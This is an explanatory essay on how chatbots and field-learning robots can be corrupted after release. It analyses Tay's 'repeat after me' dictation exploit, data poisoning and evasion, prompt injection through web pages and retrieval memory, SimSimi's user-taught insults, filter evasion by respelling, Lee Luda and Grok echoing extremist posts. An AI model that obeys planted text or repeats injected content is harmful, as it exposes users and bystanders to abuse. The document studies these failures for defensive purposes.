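# What Tay and other user-corrupted chatbots can teach about robots and vehicles that learn from field experience

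## How users and surroundings can change a system after release

Most software changes only when its makers release a new version. Some machine-learning systems also change because their operators keep training them on what happens in use. The standard example of this going wrong is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users got to post racist abuse within a day of its launch in March 2016. Operators now train robots and vehicles on field experience too. Can we predict anything about those machines from how the public corrupted a chatbot?

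Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, class Tay as "learning software", meaning any software that changes its program in response to its interactions. They argue that ordinary software is fixed at release, and somebody on the team understands the code well enough to trace an error to its cause. Because learning software keeps changing after release, its developers should expect behaviour they did not foresee. In 2008 the three had already written that everyone who deploys an artificial agent shares responsibility for the harm it does, using an internet bot and an agent controlling a physical robot as examples.

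Systems that learn from field experience include a chatbot that adjusts itself after every message and, if the term is used loosely, a fleet of robots whose engineers retrain them on checked recordings every few months and don't change them in between. Whether both share Tay's weakness depends on how an outsider's behaviour affects the system, how long the effect lasts and how many machines it reaches.

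### The learning loop

Learning after release usually repeats five steps: collecting data, selecting which data to use, labelling it, updating the system, and releasing the update. Two invented examples are a chatbot that answers questions for an online shop and a robot, one of a few hundred, that delivers parcels along pavements. The robot steers by a policy, a learned model that turns what the robot senses into actions. The chatbot and the policy both consist of weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

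The operators first collect experience. The shop stores conversations and any thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from customers. The robots store camera images, speeds, steering commands and every intervention, meaning a moment when a human takes control. The operators then select from these records, since most of what a delivery robot records is empty pavement. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives the example of a fleet of drawer-opening robots that upload every operator takeover and every pull whose force falls outside the expected range, but only a sample of the routine successes.

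Labelling attaches a judgement to each selected example. For the chatbot, the label can be a customer's thumbs-down, or a member of staff can reread the conversation and write the answer the chatbot should have given. For the robot, the label may be only "delivered" or "failed". An intervention gives more information because it shows what the human did instead. The update step trains the model on these examples, which changes its weights. In the release step, the new weights replace the old ones on the shop's server all at once, while the robots download them, perhaps ten machines before the rest.

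*Physical AI* writes the loop as a set of formulas. Without the simulator that it recalibrates in the same step, they come to this:

$$D_{k+1} = D_k \cup \mathrm{Curate}(\mathrm{Collect}(\pi_k)), \qquad \pi_{k+1} = \mathrm{Accept}(\mathrm{Train}(D_{k+1}),\ \pi_k)$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the policy after $k$ rounds and $D_k$ is the training data gathered so far. Curate both selects and labels data. Accept keeps the newly trained policy only if it beats the old one on tests that are never used for training.

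The current policy is part of Collect, so the robot's behaviour shapes its own later training data. A robot that has learned to avoid a street also stops recording that street, and later data will hold little that could correct the habit. The dataset only grows, so a bad recording that passes Curate once is used in every later round until somebody removes it. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), on a fleet of 96 robots, instead describes a rolling window of recent successes, from which old recordings eventually drop out. The acceptance test also becomes less reliable over time, because repeated decisions against one test set gradually fit the policy to that set, so operators have to refresh it from time to time.

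### Routes by which outside input changes behaviour

An outsider does not always need the loop. Much of what people make chatbots do involves no training whatever.

In the simplest case, dictation, a customer tells the shop's chatbot to repeat a sentence, and it does. Other customers still get the same chatbot as before, although they may well see the sentence if the bot posts in public. PCWorld reported in 2016 a common belief that Tay also learned the phrases it repeated, which would be a different and more serious problem. For the delivery robot, the closest equivalent is a passer-by who steps into its path and makes it stop. When the passer-by moves away, the robot drives on as before.

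A chatbot also responds to everything else it reads during a conversation, including earlier messages and any web pages or documents it opens. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, traces many attacks on language models to a design in which instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. A line in a web page can therefore act as a command. The text influences the model for as long as the model can still read it, normally until the conversation ends. What one customer types affects only that customer, but a doctored web page affects every conversation in which a chatbot opens it, for as long as the page stays up. A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language could likewise treat a written sign as a command.

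Memory, meaning text or records that a system stores and consults later without any change to its weights, lasts longer. One common form is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant passages in a separate store and gives them to the model along with the question. Vassilev and colleagues point out that this lets operators change what a system knows without retraining it. Anyone else who can write to the store can do the same. An entry stays until somebody deletes or overwrites it, and its reach depends on who shares the store. A note in one customer's personal memory affects only that customer, while a false entry in the shop's common product database affects everybody who asks about the product. Similarly, if one delivery robot marks a gate as closed on a shared map, the whole fleet will take a longer route that same afternoon, without any retraining.

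Ratings work differently because they have no effect until training uses them as a feedback signal for which behaviour to favour. Many deployed systems receive such signals. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that deployed systems should go on learning, lists the engagement that recommendation systems observe, the completed rides that ride-sharing platforms track and the rate at which programmers accept a coding assistant's suggestions. Once an update incorporates ratings, the change affects everyone who uses the new model, including people who never rated anything. It lasts until further training gradually undoes it or the operator returns to an earlier version (a rollback).

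*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) shows the cycle at small scale. The researchers trained language models on logs of user feedback, ran the updated models on new tasks, collected feedback on the answers and trained again. Performance on a fixed test rose after both rounds. However, a simulator played the user in the second round, so the result shows that feedback logs can improve a model but not what happens when people give feedback to damage it.

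The remaining route is training on recorded experience itself, such as the words of a conversation or a robot's images and movements. People don't have to rate anything to contribute, and those who have never heard of the delivery company supply it with training data by walking past its robots. As with ratings, the change reaches every user or machine that gets the new weights, and it can last through the next few updates. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, use "persistence" to mean how well a planted behaviour survives new conditions, such as further training on clean data.

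One event can affect a system by several of these routes. A sentence that a user dictates to a chatbot normally has no effect after the reply, but it becomes a training example if the shop stores the conversation and the sentence passes data selection. An observer cannot tell from the offensive output alone whether a chatbot repeated something, looked it up or learned it.

### Online learning, batch retraining and fleet learning

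Operators update models after release at very different speeds. In online learning, a model updates continually from its experience in use. In batch retraining, the operator updates it at intervals from a fixed set of collected data. *When to Retrain* (2026), a comparison of retraining schedules for models that work on streaming data, cites industrial reports in which a full retraining run takes hours to days. It also found that the two approaches differ in more than accuracy, since a different retraining schedule worked best when a model updated on every example.

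The *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a current system near the online end. Users' actions enter a queue, a trainer uses them to update the model, and a new version goes live every ten minutes. *Robot-Powered Data Flywheels* (Grannen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a library robot whose model is retrained in batches. The robot photographs bookshelves, a program checks the model's reading of each photograph against the library catalogue, and training on the accepted photographs then takes between one and seven hours. Each round starts again from the original pretrained model and uses all the data accepted so far, so deleting a bad photograph before the next round removes its influence on the next model. Removing the influence of bad data is harder when a model carries its weights forward from update to update, because rolling back to an earlier version also discards whatever good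 the model has learned since.

Many systems fall between the two. *Interactive Training* (2025) reports on a public demonstration model that imitates a computer's screen. The researchers collected 746 recorded sessions from real users over 14 days, as in batch learning, but uploaded new versions to the public site while training was still running. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey, describes deployments that learn online while analysts work on the batch of data gathered up to a certain date. Many other systems do neither, and a robot may record everything it sees without learning from it. According to *Position*, agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) typically stop learning once they are in the field.

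Theorists of online learning have long allowed for hostile surroundings. The textbook *Machine Learning* (Seldin, 2025) sorts online problems partly by "environmental resistance" and derives guarantees for both random and adversarial environments. The guarantees concern regret, which compares the learner's results with those of the best rule in hindsight from some restricted set. They offer limited reassurance because regret is calculated from the feedback as given. If hostile users supply that feedback, a learner with low regret has learned to please them.

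Fleet learning pools the experience of many deployed robots or vehicles to improve a control model they share, either online or in batches. *Learning from Fleet Experience* describes the aim as letting experience from individual robots benefit the whole fleet. Sharing would also spread mistakes. If a group of teenagers taught our delivery robot something stupid, a shared policy could pass it on to robots in another city, whereas only our robot would be affected if it learned just from its own rounds. The mistake would not necessarily reach every robot at once, since robots in a fleet can run different versions of the policy while learning proceeds.

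### Poisoning a model and fooling one

Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data, by inserting or modifying examples. Training data includes labels, and also ratings if the system trains on them. Their taxonomy treats control of the examples without control of the labels as a separate and often more realistic case, since someone else frequently does the labelling. Fendley and colleagues found that some researchers also say "poisoning" when the attacker runs the training and hands over a corrupted model. That attack is better called model poisoning, and members of the public dealing with a chatbot or a delivery robot cannot carry it out.

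The taxonomy calls an attack evasion when the attacker alters a trained model's input to cause an error, without changing the model. Well-known demonstrations have made vision systems read stop signs as speed limit signs. If somebody alters a sign on our robot's route, every robot that passes may misread it, but the weights stay the same and the errors stop when somebody cleans the sign. Poisoning would require pictures of the altered sign to enter the training data and change how the robots read signs elsewhere, even after the original is clean. The same altered sign can do both, because a robot that misreads it also records the scene, and the recording may go into the next training round.

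Poisoning can also affect systems that learn from physical equipment rather than conversation. One attack in the taxonomy targets programs that monitor industrial plants for intrusions. Normal readings drift as a plant ages, so operators often retrain these programs on data from the running plant. An attacker can exploit this routine retraining by imitating the signals of a corrupted sensor, which can train the program to overlook a real attack later. Researchers have proposed this attack, but it is not among the taxonomy's real incidents.

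Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. But they also list incidents in which outsiders managed it, involving Tay, Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal, a service that classifies malicious software. According to their taxonomy, these systems all kept updating on whatever the public sent them. The difficulty therefore depends on the system, and poisoning is not hard when an attacker's messages go straight into the training data.

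### How fleets are supposed to differ from chatbots

Robots and vehicles supposedly have some protection that Tay lacked. Their operators retrain them more slowly, which would leave time to notice a problem before it spreads. False experience is harder to produce, because somebody has to stage it with real objects, people or events in front of a machine, whereas a chatbot's users only have to type. People or programs also choose, check and label the recorded data before any training.

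## Tay: what happened in sixteen hours and how much of it was learning

There is less evidence than most retellings suggest that users taught Tay to be abusive, which is what comparisons between Tay and a learning robot assume. As far as outsiders could tell, users dictated most of the posts that made Tay notorious. The few offensive replies that nobody dictated may have come from text that Microsoft trained Tay on before the launch.

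### From launch to shutdown

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on 23 March 2016. The company's research division and Bing search team had built it to write like a 19-year-old American and to chat with people on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Microsoft had trained Tay's language on anonymised public data, and that the bot would record conversations to tailor its speech to specific people.

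Outsiders later reconstructed the day from public posts. *Tay AI*, on the internet culture encyclopedia Know Your Meme, gives 8:14 am for the first tweet and about 2 pm Eastern time for the first post about Tay on /pol/, the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan. Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science at George Mason University, reviewed the 4chan threads on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016), and put the first one at 11:00. He marked updates to his post as Pacific time, which is three hours behind Eastern, so the two times probably match. If so, his other times also need three hours added to convert them to Eastern.

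| Eastern time | Time given by Thomas | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 8:14 | | Tay's first tweet |
| about 14:00 | 11:00 | First 4chan thread about Tay |
| about 19:50 | about 16:50 | A Twitter user finds that "repeat after me" works |
| 19:55 | 16:55 | Somebody posts instructions on 4chan |
| just after midnight | | Tay's last tweet |

On this reading, people from 4chan baited Tay for almost six hours before anyone found the command, and Tay stayed online for a little over four hours afterwards. Thomas describes the early baiting as enthusiastic but essentially random. The thread drew 315 replies, and many of its readers' messages to Tay were about Hitler or Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in the video game industry.

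The crude command "repeat after me" made Tay post whatever the user typed next. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* shows one user first trying to draw an anti-Semitic remark out of Tay in ordinary conversation. When Tay replied that it wasn't one to comment on such issues, the user switched to the command. Users also abused a game in which Tay circled a face in a photo and added a caption, by sending it pictures of Hitler.

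Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets before it stopped, according to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), or about 100 a minute over sixteen hours. In its last tweet, Tay wrote that it needed sleep. Microsoft deleted many of the worst tweets, but people had already saved and shared them.

Microsoft's spokeswoman called the abuse of Tay a coordinated effort, and Gizmodo found numerous 4chan threads about trolling the bot. A later retrospective in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, describes a 4chan post that urged people to inundate Tay with abusive language. People were certainly encouraging each other and sharing a method. But the method worked for one person acting alone, so coordination mainly increased the number of offensive tweets. It would have mattered much more if Tay was learning, because many people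 sending similar messages could then have outweighed its ordinary users.

A week later, on 30 March, Microsoft accidentally switched Tay back on while working on its programming, as Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016) recounts. Without any provocation from trolls, Tay soon began telling users several times a second that they were too fast and should take a rest. It sent 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes before Microsoft took it offline again. The tweets mentioned Tay's own account name, so it may have been replying to itself. Thomas suspected somebody had hacked the account, but Microsoft said it had made a mistake.

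### What Microsoft admitted

In its first statement, on 24 March, Microsoft attributed the trouble to learning. The company said Tay was a machine learning project and that "as it learns" some of its responses reflected the way some people were talking to it. The next day Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologised for "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets". He blamed a coordinated attack by some people who had exploited a vulnerability, and took full responsibility for not foreseeing it. He did not name the vulnerability, and Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, noted that he admitted a "critical oversight" without explaining what it was.

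In the passage that Miller and colleagues quote, Lee wrote that the team had implemented a lot of filtering, run extensive user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions. Microsoft sources told BuzzFeed News that Tay had filters for vulgarity. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) mentions prepared responses on sensitive subjects such as the death of Eric Garner after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold, and Thomas found a similar rule for Gamergate. The exchange in which Tay declined to comment and then repeated a dictated remark suggests that the filters covered replies Tay composed but missed text users supplied. Volunteers in a user study probably had little reason to look for that gap.

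The standard security record of the case goes further than Microsoft did and describes data poisoning in the full sense. It is the "Tay Poisoning" entry in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the American research organisation MITRE. According to the entry, Tay used its conversations as training data, and 4chan users reached it through Twitter. They used "repeat after me" to skew that data towards racist language, which Tay then repeated unprompted to innocent users.

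However, the entry cites Microsoft's apology, a magazine article and two other databases of incidents and vulnerabilities. Only the apology comes from people who had access to the system, and it does not describe how Tay learned. If the entry and the NIST taxonomy have both misclassified Tay, poisoning by the public has a shorter history than they suggest.

### The evidence for dictation

Davi Ottenheimer argued within days that the abuse had nothing to do with learning. In *Repeat After Me* (2016), a post on his blog flyingpenguin, he reports analysing tens of thousands of tweets and finding that the cause was "almost always dictation". He compares the "repeat after me" command to a test card that a shop's payment terminal still accepts after going into service. He says so many people thought Tay had learned the abuse because users' screenshots showed only its reply and not the instruction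 before it.

This is probably the largest check that anyone outside Microsoft made, but it is hard to rely on. Ottenheimer gives no percentages, and he describes the sample of conversations he posted as small and non-random. He also cites The Verge as having reached the same conclusion, but The Verge's finding was weaker. It found that many of Tay's nastiest tweets were copies, while some of its weirder ones were unprompted.

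Thomas at first took the opposite view, writing that dictated phrases had entered Tay's language system and that Tay reused them more and more as the trolls kept talking to it. This is essentially the account in MITRE ATLAS. He soon withdrew the claim in an update, because he had searched for later reuse of dictated text and found none. As far as he could see, Tay repeated the text once, directly after the prompt, and people then spread it through retweets and screenshots.

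One person's failed search can't prove that reuse never happened, especially when Microsoft was deleting tweets and the conversations on Kik and GroupMe were private. But Thomas had good reason to want an example, which would have confirmed what he had just published. MITRE ATLAS doesn't give an example either.

Thomas had less success in explaining where the command came from. He thought it sounded too much like an order to come from a model for casual chat, and was more likely a hand-written rule that developers had forgotten to remove. His *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (Exploring Possibility Space, 2016) reports rules for "repeat after me" and "repeat this" in a version of ALICE, an older open-source chatbot, and infers that Tay used the same library or a similar one. But the ALICE rule for "repeat after me" was a refusal to play word games, and when he tried the phrase on a live version,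 it replied with three dots. Only "repeat this" produced a copy. Older chatbots therefore had rules of this kind, but Thomas had no evidence that Tay had inherited them. Ottenheimer nevertheless calls the result scientific proof. Microsoft has never confirmed whether the command was a planned feature or a leftover.

### Abuse that was there before the launch

Stephen Merity argued in *TayAndYou* (2016) that the internet had not corrupted Tay, because the abuse was already in its training data and it may have done no online learning. His evidence was that Tay's replies often matched older tweets. He gives the example of a reply that had seemed witty until he found the same response in a tweet from a month earlier. He thought most of the replies that attracted attention, clever or offensive, were near-copies of this kind. If he is right, anyone who asked the wrong question at 8:15 in the morning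 could have got an abusive answer.

The number of tweets made offensive replies more likely to come to light. If only one in a thousand of Tay's replies had been offensive, its 96,000 tweets would still have included 96 offensive ones, and thousands of people were looking.

Merity had no access to the training data, though, and a recycled witty reply doesn't show that the offensive ones were recycled too. He was also guessing that Tay, like an experimental chatbot from Google, used a recurrent neural network, which produces a reply word by word. Near-copies could just as well come from a program that looks up old replies and posts the closest match.

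An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog described something like that. The commenter claimed to have worked on Tay in its early stages and wrote that it was a search engine and had nothing to do with AI. This would fit Merity's near-copies, but it is weak evidence. Nobody has established who the commenter was, and they said they had left Microsoft's research division because they disagreed with the project's direction, so they may not have known what Microsoft finally released. Even if the claim is true, the users could still be responsible, because people can manipulate a search engine by planting text for it to find. The commenter drew a comparison with a "googlebomb", which is a manipulation of that sort.

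Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, made a related objection in MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016). He thought it hard to apply the word "learning" to what Tay did, which was to record users' words, slice them up and reassemble them. But he also wrote that Microsoft had designed Tay to use this material in both personal replies and public tweets. If so, whether or not we call it learning, Tay had a memory, and one person's words could reach another without any training.

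The launch publicity doesn't make clear whether what Tay learned from one user changed what it said to others. Walker (2016), in the magazine *Reason*, quotes one of Tay's developers, who promised that Tay would get smarter "in terms of how she can speak to you". Together with the report that Tay recorded conversations to tailor its speech to specific people, this could mean that it kept a separate record for each user. If so, an abusive user would have made Tay abusive only in their own conversations.

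### The replies nobody dictated

Dictation doesn't explain all of Tay's offensive tweets. In the best-known exception, a user asked Tay during an unremarkable conversation whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay replied that "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Thomas looked at a cached copy of the thread and agreed that nobody had told Tay to repeat this. Ottenheimer is right that The Guardian, which publicised the exchange, found only a couple of such sequences among nearly 100,000 tweets, but their rarity doesn't explain why Tay wrote the sentence.

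Thomas thought that a sentence generator drawing on a large body of text had linked Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism and then attached them to the wrong man. He suggested that a question about Christianity might have produced the same sentence with Jesus in it, and that nobody would have minded. His explanation doesn't require hostile users, and neither does Merity's if the words came from older tweets. Tay may instead have picked up the association from people who had been sending it messages about Hitler that day. The Verge's copy of the tweet shows the date but not the time, so it doesn't establish how much of the baiting had already happened.

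Other unprompted replies contradicted each other. When users mentioned Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, Tay praised her warmly on one occasion and made a transphobic remark on another. The Verge found that users had dictated neither reply. Within 15 hours Tay also called feminism a cancer and said it loved feminism. If hostile users had steadily retrained Tay, its answers should have got worse during the day. The contradictions look more like a random draw from Twitter, where people hold both opinions. But friendly users were talking to Tay too, and a bot that learned from everyone would also contradict itself.

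It is just as hard to tell where Tay got the answer "it was made up" when asked whether the Holocaust had happened. New America traces such replies to associations in Tay's training material and in what it encountered afterwards, without separating the two. A screenshot of the exchange on Know Your Meme shows the time as 10:25 pm. If that is Eastern time, the instructions for dictating to Tay had been on 4chan for two and a half hours, but if the screenshot came from somebody in Britain, nobody had found the command yet.

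Some sources claim that Tay learned more than this. Know Your Meme states that Tay began to raise themes from /pol/ with people who hadn't mentioned them, and BuzzFeed News says that Tay absorbed the abuse and then produced it on its own. But Know Your Meme relies on a screenshot hosted on 4chan, and in many of BuzzFeed News's most glaring examples, Tay was repeating what users had dictated. As Thomas warned about similar images, a screenshot posted by a troll is poor evidence of what came earlier in the conversation.

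Chatbots can pick up abuse from users this quickly. Thomas quotes the developer of a homemade bot that turned racist a day or two after going live. The developer used logs to trace the behavior to one particularly vitriolic user. Months later the bot was much less racist but still produced an occasional slur. This is an anecdote from a web forum about a much simpler program than Tay, but the developer had logs, which nobody studying Tay from outside had.

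Microsoft could settle much of this if it still has the records. It could search for the wording of the unprompted replies, first in the data from before the launch and then in what users wrote that day. It could also ask the same questions of the version of Tay it released in the morning and the version it shut down at midnight. But the company has published no technical account, and it described the training data only as relevant public data that it had modelled, cleaned and filtered. We therefore don't know whether Tay's weights changed on 23 March, or whether anything it stored from one user reached another.

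Most plausibly, users dictated most of the notorious posts and older training data produced most of the others. Learning from users may have contributed, but nobody has published a clear instance of it. Tay is therefore a poor guide to how quickly hostile experience can change the shared policy of a robot fleet. It is better evidence of the danger of leaving a direct command open to strangers. A delivery robot would have the same weakness if it had a forgotten voice command that any passer-by could use, and neither slow retraining nor careful data selection would protect against that.

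The right remedy also depends on the cause. Hammond lists the fixes people proposed at the time: a list of forbidden terms, a rule against learning from a single user, a ban on using newly learned material in public, and a human moderator. Limits on learning would not have stopped dictation, but removing the command would have. Hammond's own proposal was to give Tay enough knowledge to recognise when somebody was playing with it and to call them out. That might have worked against dictation, but it would not have helped when an innocent question brought out something nasty from the training data.

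### Why XiaoIce fared differently

Microsoft had some reason to expect a better result. It had released a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China in 2014. Vanian reports that by the time Tay launched, XiaoIce was chatting with 15 million of its 40 million followers on the social network Weibo. Lee wrote that this success made the company wonder whether such a bot would be as captivating in a radically different culture.

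Vanian attributes the difference to censorship. XiaoIce absorbed language from a heavily regulated web, and local watchdogs would probably have shut down anyone who tried to troll it. Censorship could have cleaned the text that XiaoIce learned from, which would have helped even if users never taught it anything, or it could have deterred people from attacking the bot once it was running. Vanian doesn't test either explanation, and censorship can't fully explain the difference. BuzzFeed News notes that Microsoft had released a similar bot in Japan without anything like the trouble with Tay, and Japan has no comparable censorship.

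People may also have used XiaoIce for different purposes than Tay. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* repeats a New York Times report that young Chinese often turned to XiaoIce when they were heartbroken or had lost a job. Somebody looking for comfort has little reason to dictate slurs, and a private chat offers no audience for them. Tay's users could make it post in public, and many of them wanted to show other people the result.

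XiaoIce's record was good evidence that millions of people would enjoy such a bot, but weak evidence of how it would respond to people determined to embarrass its owner. Similarly, a delivery robot's two years of work in a quiet suburb are weak evidence of how it will perform on a street where bored teenagers may interfere with it.

### Do developers of learning software owe the public more?

Much of the early commentary blamed Twitter users for corrupting Tay. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, published a piece observing that people tended to blame the trolls rather than the designers for failing to make Tay troll-proof. New America sided with critics who saw a series of design flaws.

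Miller and colleagues argue that anyone who lets learning software deal with the public has an "additional burden of care" beyond the duties for ordinary software. In their view, not knowing how a program will change doesn't excuse the developers who release it. In a 2011 paper, they had already written that they preferred artificial agents to be "boringly predictable".

They make four demands as a result. Developers should control the environment in which the software first learns, so that it reinforces good behaviour and isolates bad. The law should protect the public, with something like the review boards that approve university experiments on people. Developers should disclose what they don't know about their system. Developers should also do more testing and filtering than usual, over a longer period, before the software affects outsiders.

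They also think Microsoft should have had people monitoring Tay for at least the first 24 hours. With proper monitoring, they argue, the public would have seen none of the offensive tweets, and the attackers would never have known whether they had succeeded. This would have required reviewers to approve every tweet before it appeared. Tay averaged 100 tweets a minute, and a reviewer who spends five seconds on each can check twelve a minute, so eight or nine reviewers at a time could have handled the average load. Microsoft could have afforded that, or it could have made Tay tweet more slowly.

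If Tay learned little, the claim that learning software always has "this sort of vulnerability" loses its main example. If the fault was a hand-written rule that copied users' text, it was an ordinary bug. Somebody could have traced it to a line of code, and a competent tester could have found it before the launch. Thomas draws this conclusion when he blames poor quality control. Microsoft would then have failed in the duties that apply to all software, and we could learn little from the case about any extra duties for learning software.

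Merity's explanation supports their argument better. A model trained on a huge collection of tweets can surprise its developers on its first day, even if it never changes again. The reason for extra care would then be that nobody can fully inspect what the model has already learned, not that it keeps learning.

Miller and colleagues support the wider version, perhaps without meaning to. To show what can go wrong when companies experiment in public, they cite a fatal crash in 2016 in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to distinguish a white lorry from the sky. They note that Autopilot was not learning software. They are troubled that the Tesla driver had agreed to take part in the experiment but the lorry driver had not. Their demands for outside review, openness and a cautious release rest at least as much on that lack of consent as on what happened to Tay. The demands would still apply to a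 fleet operator that froze its robots' weights, because the people on the pavement still wouldn't have agreed to take part.

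## Chatbots steered through stored text, live posts and memory

Users dictated most of Tay's abusive messages to it, which doesn't affect a system after it replies. Text that a chatbot stores and retrieves can do harm for years, and some companies let anyone add to it. SimSimi, a chatbot that a South Korean company launched in 2002, draws its replies from stored text that anyone can add to.

### SimSimi's taught replies

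A user teaches SimSimi by typing a question and the answer it should give. If the program has no answer to a message, it prompts the user to supply one, and according to *Chatbots' Empathetic Conversations and Responses* these answers go into one main database. *Detecting Offensive Language in an Open Chatbot Platform* (Song, Hong and colleagues, 2024) reports a total of 141.6 million taught pairs. To reply to a message, the program searches the pairs for the best match and sends the stored answer, regardless of who taught it.

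In March 2017, pupils in Ireland used SimSimi to bully each other. It was then the most downloaded app in the country, according to The Irish Times' *SimSimi app linked to bullying suspends access to Irish users*. A pupil could teach it an insult as the answer to a classmate's name, and anyone who typed the name, including the classmate, would read the insult. One critic told The Journal that she could teach the app to say "absolutely anything about you".

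The bullies didn't need to coordinate. Few people type any particular pupil's name, so the database probably held few other answers to it, and the chatbot could end up giving an answer that had been taught only once. A common question like "how are you?" must have many taught answers, so a single nasty one would seldom come up.

The company behind SimSimi cut off its Irish users, who found a message reading "I do not talk in Ireland for a while." The BBC's *Anti-bullying campaigners call for a ban on chatbot app SimSimi* reports that campaigners had by then collected 5,000 signatures in five days. Thailand had already banned the app in 2012, after users taught it to insult politicians. In 2018 the company suspended it in Brazil too, after complaints about sexual language and death threats. Blocking a country stops the replies there, but what users taught the app stays in its database.

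The database may also have harmed people who had never opened SimSimi. The dating game Boyfriend Maker, rated for ages four and over, used SimSimi's chat engine. Apple removed the game from its store in November 2012 over references to violent sexual acts and paedophilia. Nobody has shown that those lines came from SimSimi's users, but the engine did reuse words from one person's chat in another's.

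Song and colleagues, who wrote their study with the company, report that raters judged a quarter of a sample of about 40,000 English pairs from the database offensive. The raters were SimSimi users, ten to a pair, so stricter judges might have found more. The company's filters didn't work very well. The study found 26,930 cases in which a user was refused and tried again with a slightly altered spelling, and nearly three quarters of these attempts got a proper answer. That filter checks what people type in conversation, but the same trick could get an insult past a list of banned words when somebody teaches it to the chatbot.

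SimSimi's makers used to blame the public for what the chatbot said. The City's *The digital playground bully* (2017) quotes their app store text, which said that the bot's words were "totally taught by users and not intended by the developer". Users did supply the words, but the company had decided to make anything one user taught the bot available to everybody. Its current App Store description limits the app to people aged 17 and over and promises to act quickly against the account behind any content that users report, so the company can apparently now trace an entry to whoever taught it.

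### Lee Luda did not learn from its users

The chatbot Lee Luda's offensive replies probably all came from text that its makers had collected before the launch. Luda nevertheless often appears next to Tay in lists of chatbots that the public corrupted, and the Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot ‘Luda’ will socialize in time* (2021) introduced it as a bot that people had "taught hate speech".

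Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, released Luda on Facebook Messenger in December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old student. South Korea's privacy regulator later investigated where its language came from, and Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* sets out the findings. The company had trained the model on about 9.4 billion messages from KakaoTalk, a Korean messaging app. These came from 600,000 users of two older Scatter Lab apps, one of which estimated a couple's affection from their messages. A separate database held 100 million messages by women in their twenties, and Luda answered by choosing one of them. Yoon (2023) writes in *이루다 Overview* that Luda searched for stored messages that suited the conversation so far, then ranked the candidates.

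On 8 January 2021 Kim Jong-yoon, the head of Scatter Lab, denied that Luda was repeating the Tay incident. He wrote that Luda would not "immediately apply" its conversations with users to its learning. He planned to train it on them later, using hostile messages as examples of what was unacceptable, and expected the first results by the end of March. Three days later the company announced that it was suspending the service (Buaeri, *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended*). If Kim's account was right, Luda went offline before it had learned anything from those conversations.

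Users could still steer it by choosing what to ask. Daum's *Lee Lu-da outed as AI Frankenstein's monster* describes a user who asked "Do you mean women's rights are not important?" and got the answer "I personally think so." That reply is harmless in most conversations, but the user's question made it offensive. Other offensive replies took less prompting. When people asked about lesbians, Luda called them disgusting. Such opinions are unsurprising in a collection of 100 million private messages.

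Some users coordinated by posting advice on message boards about how to draw Luda into sexual conversations. This led more people to try it, but one person's chat did not change Luda's replies to the next person. The offensive replies spread as screenshots. In an interview with 채 (2021), in *Lee Lu-da 2.0*, Kim later claimed that 19 of about 20 controversial screenshots were fakes or composites. However, he was answering a question about leaked personal data, and his company had already apologised for Luda's discriminatory remarks.

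The same interview explains why Luda's filter failed. Scatter Lab had tested the bot on some 2,000 people for about six months and banned the biased and violent words that came up. Then 820,000 people talked to it and found many other ways to get a nasty reply. A list of banned words also can't catch a reply like "I personally think so", which can endorse a biased statement without using a banned word.

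Koo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* reports that Scatter Lab decided to discard both the database and the model. It replaced them in 2022 with a model that writes its own sentences, and added a system that detects and penalises abusive users. Asia Economy's *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* reports that 99.56% of a random sample of the new replies were safe, which leaves about one unsafe reply in 227. Yoon points out that a database of replies is easier to control than a model that writes them, because developers can filter out the bad entries. With 100 million entries, however, developers first have to find the bad ones.

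### Grok and the posts it read

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, where it replies to people in public. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes the explanation xAI published later that week. xAI said it had updated code that ran before the language model and was independent of it. For 16 hours, outdated instructions in that code made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones.

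On this account, Grok made antisemitic statements because it repeated views from the X posts it read while composing its replies, not because users had trained it to. Many of the people who wrote those posts may not have been thinking about Grok, and xAI did not describe any coordinated campaign. The company also accepted that its own instructions had contributed. One of them told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which was harmful when the post was by a Nazi.

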